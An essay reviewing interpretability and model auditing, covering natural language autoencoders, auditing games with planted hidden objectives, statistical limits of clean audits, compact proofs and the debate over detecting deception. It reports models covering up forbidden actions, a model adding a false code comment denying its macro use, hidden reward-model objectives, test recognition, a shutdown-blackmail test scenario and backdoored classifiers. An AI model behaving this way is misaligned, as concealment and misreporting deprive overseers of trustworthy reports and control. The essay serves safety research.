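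Recent work shows how far off such an understanding is. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe the ambitious hope as reading a network the way people read a computer program. One obstacle is that networks represent many concepts in few dimensions, so components that never work together on real text can still be strongly connected. Someone who read those connections as a program would see functions that don't exist. Anthropic had earlier noticed in Claude 3.5 Haiku that many connections between features went unused across millions of words and word fragments. To study the problem, Turner and colleagues trained a language model with a single layer.

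### Training a model to do the explaining

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) tries to combine the two positions. It agrees that research needs tasks with measurable results, and also that much of what happens inside networks is built up from parts, a structure that simple tools ignore. It proposes training an AI assistant on a task that the assistant can do well only by learning about another model's internals, such as predicting that model's behaviour from its activations. In one version, an encoder compresses the activations into a short list of active concepts, which a person can inspect, and a separate decoder has to answer questions using only that list.

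The assistant is supposed to have the full understanding, while the person gets answers she can check. This is attractive for monitoring because she can test the assistant on thousands of interventions and learn its error rates. But the argument that it would come to understand the model completely holds, at best, with unlimited data and computing. Short of that, it might do well by using shortcuts that work on its training data, which is the same objection that Joshi and colleagues raise. The person would also be relying on one network's explanation of another, and the list of concepts would need its own tests of faithfulness.

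### Where Anthropic now stands

Anthropic's interpretability team was the most prominent defender of the ambitious programme. Lindsey writes that its main focus used to be a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully, by breaking their mechanisms into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year the team has shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while keeping some basic research on how models think and generalise. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, so the interpretability teams at two leading laboratories now put most of their effort into pragmatic work. The shift is evidence of what experienced researchers expect to be useful soon, and urgency explains much of it. It doesn't show that Gao is wrong about what would be most valuable in the end.

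One of Lindsey's reasons for the change is the decline of the chain of thought. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, monitors will have to read activations directly, and the team is working on ways to do that. An approximate reading is enough for this purpose if the team can establish its error rates on real misbehaviour.

The team's other main task tolerates less error. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and Anthropic wants to find out why and explain it publicly. Lindsey says that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of its situation drove the decision. Both questions are about what caused a single event. An investigator can use a probe that is right 95% of the time to choose which of a million conversations to read. To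 explain what the model did in one of them, she needs evidence that it would have acted differently without the thought that the probe reported.

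## Auditing a model for faults and certifying that it has none

An auditor is often given a model that seems to behave well and has to say whether it has a serious fault. She starts with less information than an investigator who wants to know why Claude attacked a computer system, because the investigator already knows what the model did.

Finding a fault in a model requires very different evidence from certifying that it has none. An auditor who suspects a particular fault can test for it, wherever the suspicion came from. To certify that the model has no such fault, she has to cover everything the model might do, including whatever her explanation leaves out.

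An explanation can therefore be very unreliable and still be good for finding faults. Suppose only 5% of the leads it produces are right, and checking each one takes an hour. After 100 hours, the auditor will have found about five real faults. The other leads take up her time but mislead nobody, because she reports only the ones that pass the check.

Now suppose she runs the model on 10,000 independent test cases and sees no failures. If the model fails in a share p of such cases, the chance of seeing none is

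(1 − p)^10,000

which drops to 5% when p is about 0.0003. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. In general, the limit after n clean trials is about 3/n. A coding agent that takes 100,000 actions a day could stay within 0.03% and still do 30 harmful things daily. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million clean trials.

The limit also holds only for inputs like the ones she tested. Lee and colleagues give the example of models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Popular datasets for this task let models learn shortcuts for getting the right answer from only one of the two sentences. More test cases from the same datasets would not have exposed the problem.

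Like testing, an explanation of how the model works can leave some inputs uncovered. Suppose a circuit accounts for 90% of a loan model's 100,000 decisions. The model could also have a rule that refuses all 500 applicants from one postcode, and all of those refusals could be among the other 10,000 decisions. The auditor couldn't rule this out from the 90% figure. Even at 99%, the remaining 1,000 decisions could include all 500 refusals. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defines faithfulness only over a stated distribution of inputs, so even a perfect score wouldn't cover applicants unlike those in the data.

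### An auditing game

Researchers can measure how well audits work by planting a fault and asking people who don't know about it to find it. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the model was first trained on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, ranging from harmless ones, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, to dangerous ones, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and hide this. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it expected reward models to score highly.

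Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts meant to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only converse with the model, as a customer would, and failed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that some of the successful teams made productive use of interpretability tools.

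One team's failure can't show which kind of access mattered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that success in the earlier work depended crucially on the training data, which is plausible, since anyone who searched the data for "reward model" would come across the Oxford study. The weights may matter less. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by the same team in which language models examined neural networks. The ability to run calculations was decisive in that experiment, and access to the weights was not.

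A developer worried about a real model may have no document that reveals a fault. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore reran the auditing game without the training data, using AI agents as auditors. They gave some agents a natural language autoencoder, the tool criticised by Šekrst and Geld that translates a model's activations into English. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with this tool found the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. A typical successful agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the autoencoder's text for that response, and found the habit described as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders yielded a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that linked the model's habits.

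A success rate of 12% can be useful because, if attempts succeed independently, 20 of them have a 92% chance of producing at least one success. However, in the game a grader who knew the answer picked out the correct reports. A real auditor would have to check all 20 reports, most of which would be wrong.

### Leads that are wrong in detail

Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders to audit its own models before releasing them. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the texts kept describing the user as someone whose first language was really Russian, long before the model wrote any Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. The researchers then suspected the training data, and found that it contained English translations of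 foreign prompts paired with answers in the original language. Retraining without those pairs would be a stricter test, but the faulty data exists whether or not the texts described the model correctly.

The texts are often wrong. When the model read a passage about Korean royal records, the text included the name of a chronicle that was not in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than names and quotations, and that claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more likely to be true. They therefore look for themes in the texts and don't rely on single claims.

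A separate audit suggests that this caution is necessary. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) examined a publicly released natural language autoencoder whose texts scored 0.84 for reconstruction. Only about 2% of the specific claims in the texts seemed to reflect anything in the activations. This is a lower bound, because the test detected only 28% of topics known to be present. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7%. Claims this unreliable can be worth following up when checks take little effort, but nobody should quote one as a finding.

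Some claims are much easier to check than others. In another case from the Opus 4.6 audit, a user asked the model to solve a sum with a tool the researchers had rigged. The correct answer was 491, the tool returned 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The texts suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and relied on that. A second method, which estimates how internal features affect a particular output, supported this account. The texts also referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. The second method didn't test that conclusion, which an auditor would care about most.

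Šekrst and Geld accept that researchers can verify hypotheses about ordinary behaviour by steering the model, tracing its features or inspecting its training data. They argue that without an independent test, a hypothesis remains a hypothesis indefinitely. The audit of Claude Mythos Preview shows how claims that are easy to confirm can mix with claims that aren't. The model had instructions not to use macros, used one anyway, and added a line of code stating that it hadn't. Anyone can confirm that by reading the code. The texts also gave a motive, to mislead whatever was grading the task, which is much harder to confirm.

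### How much a clean audit shows

An audit that finds nothing is informative only if it would probably have found a fault had there been one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that her method would uncover one 12% of the time. If she finds nothing, the chance of a hidden objective falls to 0.088/(0.088 + 0.9), or 8.9%. If her method would uncover one 95% of the time, the chance would fall to 0.6%.

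Twenty clean attempts with the weaker method would also bring the chance below 1%, but only if the attempts fail independently. In the rerun of the auditing game, autoencoders that read a later layer of the model never mentioned reward models, although they often mentioned particular biases. Twenty attempts with one of those autoencoders could easily have all failed for the same reason.

The tool can also miss something the model states openly. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and the researchers see whether it tries blackmail. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test. The autoencoder detected this suspicion less often than the model stated it, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 words or word fragments from each long response. Even the autoencoder's texts for words right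 next to an open statement gave no sign of the suspicion.

Certification is harder if the model can recognise tests. Anthropic reports signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat these figures as relative, not as true rates. If a model can tell tests from ordinary use, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 could, tests that find no fault are not a sample of ordinary use, so the limit of 3/n applies only to tests.

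To judge how strongly a clean audit suggests that a model has no faults, the auditor needs to know how often the audit detects the kind of fault the model might have. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents 56 language models built to help measure such detection rates. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret political loyalty, and does not admit to it when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the target and did not examine its internal workings.

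Audit success also varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from invented documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against confessing made audits harder. The model in the auditing game learned about its objective from invented documents, so it may have been easier to audit. As with tests of monitors, the planted examples may not resemble real faults, and no one can measure the detection rate for faults that nobody has found.

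### Proofs that cover every input

Mathematical proof is an alternative to sampling. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to turn an explanation of a network into a guarantee about all its inputs. They trained 151 tiny networks to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to test them all, and the networks were right on 99.92% of them on average.

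Gross and colleagues worked out how the networks do this. A network pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and then copies the number it is attending to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. They used this account to design a calculation C and proved, for every network with this architecture, that

C(weights) ≤ accuracy over all inputs

Running C on a trained network gives a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy. The explanation determines which parts of the network C computes exactly and which parts it simplifies. Where the explanation leaves something open, C uses the worst possible value, so a bad explanation makes the bound weak but never false.

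| Proof | What it takes from the explanation | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing, since it tries every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The network's separate paths, and that order hardly matters | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also that attention depends mainly on a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without a trick for combining worst cases | The same | 2 million | 34.9% |

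Understanding the network made the proof millions of times shorter, but each simplification weakened the guarantee. Gross and colleagues also found that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. Some of the short proofs treat attention as if it depended only on the size of the number being read, which is closer to the truth in some of the 151 networks than in others. The guarantee was tighter in the networks where this was more accurate, though the proofs were equally long. The evidence is only suggestive, because even in the clearest group of proofs, the accuracy of this simplification accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

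These guarantees are far from certifying that a fault is absent. A guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% allows errors on almost 800,000 inputs. Testing one of the networks on 10,000 random inputs would turn up about eight mistakes, enough to conclude with 95% confidence that its accuracy is above 99.8%. Sampling therefore gives a better figure for average accuracy, though with less certainty. A proof would be more useful for a claim that sampling can't establish, such as that the network never gives a particular answer, but that claim requires a guarantee with no exceptions.

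Gross and colleagues identify a serious obstacle to longer calculations. The attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices, and simplifying each one introduces a small error. In practice these errors largely stay small, but unless someone can explain why, the proof has to assume that they combine in the worst way. The estimated total error can then be orders of magnitude too large, which makes the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists for why the errors don't build up, and suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases.

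*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method as a way to grade any explanation of a model's mechanism, and says that later papers by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues also use it. Hadad and colleagues pursue a similar aim with verified circuits for small image models. Large language models would be harder to certify because they have many more layers in which errors can build up. Certifying them would also require an exact statement of the fault. That is easy when the model's task is to pick the largest of four numbers, but nobody knows how to write down "does not deceive its users" as a condition on a model's outputs.

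### Whether a scan could rule out deception

Amodei argues that safety requires looking inside models. Like Gao, he doubts that behaviour alone would reveal a deceptive model, and he compares relying on it to asking somebody whether he is a terrorist. He wants a kind of brain scan that would be very likely to identify a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. In 2025 he bet that this would be possible within five to ten years, and said that Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. But Anthropic had so far found just over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case Anthropic had found about 3% at most.

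Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind once held this view but argued against it in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He agrees that behaviour is an unreliable guide but thinks the argument for interpretability holds it to a lower standard. Interpretability tools also miss things, and researchers have no ground truth to check them against. Models may contain many rare special cases that nobody has explained, and a capable system might learn to arrange its computation so that the tools can't read it. He asks whether understanding 99% or even 99.99% of a model would be enough to say that it contains no mechanism for deception. He is more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model *is* misaligned, but thinks that failing to show it "tells us little".

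Nanda's reasons apply to any method that explains only part of a model, so they seem right for existing tools. They are weaker as a forecast. He says he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve, and that his view of the field's long-term limits is a very strong claim he isn't that confident in.

One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the remaining 0.1%, along with any deception hidden in it. This would help, because nobody would then need to prove anything about the part left out. Another reader agreed in principle but said that no explanation so far had accounted for more than 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models it was meant to explain. In a further reply, someone worried that many pieces that each make sense could do something unexpected in combination.

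Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Nanda added a note to his essay acknowledging that Amodei hadn't quite claimed that interpretability was the only reliable way to detect deception. A scan that finds most problems can't certify that there are none. How much reassurance a clean scan gives depends on its detection rate, and Amodei and Nanda differ over how high that rate can get. The rerun of the auditing game supports both of them to some extent. Reading the model's activations raised the success rate from under 3% to at least 12%, a real gain on a task where behaviour alone revealed little, but a clean result at that rate would not be reassuring.

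Nanda instead proposes combining several imperfect methods. Suppose a probe misses 40% of deceptive actions and a monitor that reads the chain of thought misses 30%. Together they miss 12% if their misses are independent, but still 30% if the probe catches only actions that the monitor also catches. An approximate method is therefore worth adding only if it catches cases that the others miss, and an auditor has to test that too.

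Another response to the essay suggests certifying that a model can't do certain things. Researchers in AI control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they have bad intentions, usually assume that no one can tell what a model wants, and try to establish limits of this kind. If a coding agent has no access to a company's bank account, it can't empty the account, whatever its goals. This limit depends on the permissions the company has granted, so certifying it doesn't require an explanation of the model. But the approach doesn't help with faults in a task the model must be able to do. A loan model must be able to refuse applicants, so restricting its permissions can't rule out unfair refusals.

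### When the audited party supplies the explanation

The auditor discussed so far wants to find the truth and chooses her own tools, but often a company explains its own model to a regulator or to the person affected. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as debugging and science, from adversarial ones, in which the explainer and the recipient have opposing interests. A bank that has refused a loan has no incentive to reveal anything that would help the applicant challenge the refusal.

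Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations of single decisions by a complicated model, such as attributions and counterfactuals, have no uniquely correct form. They identify several choices that affect the result:

| Choice | What Bordt and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Method | Four methods gave markedly different attributions for the same decision |
| Settings and selection | One method found over 100 counterfactuals for each person in a credit dataset with 20 features |
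| The model itself | Two models that agreed on 94% of predictions had different attributions, even for people they treated alike |
| Comparison group | Changing the group shifted almost all of an attribution from one feature to another |

A developer can tolerate this ambiguity because, if two methods disagree about why her model fails, she can test both answers, and she gains nothing by fooling herself. An interested party can pick whichever answer suits it. For example, a lender could keep a postcode penalty out of its notices by comparing refused applicants with approved ones from the same postcode. The lender could easily defend this choice, because there are good reasons to compare people with similar records. Every number in the explanation would be accurate, so an examiner who noticed the omission would have trouble accusing the lender of lying.

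The examiner could check whether the explanation matches the model only if she could run the model. Bordt and colleagues point out that she could then ignore the explanation and test the model directly. To look for discrimination by postcode, for example, she could submit 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in postcode and count how often the decision changes. With the source code and training data she could do more, such as retrain the model, but she still couldn't determine which explanation was right.

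Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations are useless once the examiner can query the model, which is true of the company's explanations but too strong in general. The examiner finds discrimination by postcode with the paired applications only because she already suspects it. An attribution she computed herself might show her a factor she hadn't thought of, which she could then test with paired applications. Bordt and colleagues allow that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, as long as she designs and runs them herself.

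A regulator could also reduce the company's freedom by fixing the method, its settings and the comparison group in advance. In effect, the rules would then include the kind of faithfulness specification that Shanklin and colleagues describe. This would probably stop the company's most convenient omissions, but the company would still choose the model. In one experiment by Bordt and colleagues, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one credit model also worked for another that had made the same decision. They argue that if society will not give companies any such discretion, it has to forbid these models and require ones that people can interpret directly.

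Audits of language models have the same problem. Anthropic chose which findings about Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to publish. It has released its training code and autoencoders for several open models, so outsiders can test the method, but they can't use these to check what Anthropic found inside Claude. A company has little reason to invent faults in its own product, so a report of faults is more credible than a report that finds none.

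A model's explanations of its own answers can also be unreliable. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) studied text classifiers that give a reason with each answer and that attackers had corrupted during training. The corruption often changed the answer without producing a reason that fitted the text, so a simple check of the reasons exposed many of the attacks. Attacks that also shaped the reasons were harder to detect. The paper concludes that explanations are "useful traces, not certificates", and that suspicious cases need human review or an independent check.

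Compact proofs are an exception, because nobody has to trust the person who supplies the explanation. A company could give a regulator an explanation of its model and the calculation that turns it into a guarantee, and the regulator could run the calculation herself. If the company had left out something important, she would get a weaker guarantee. She would need the model's weights, and someone would have to extend the method from networks that compare four numbers to models that companies use.
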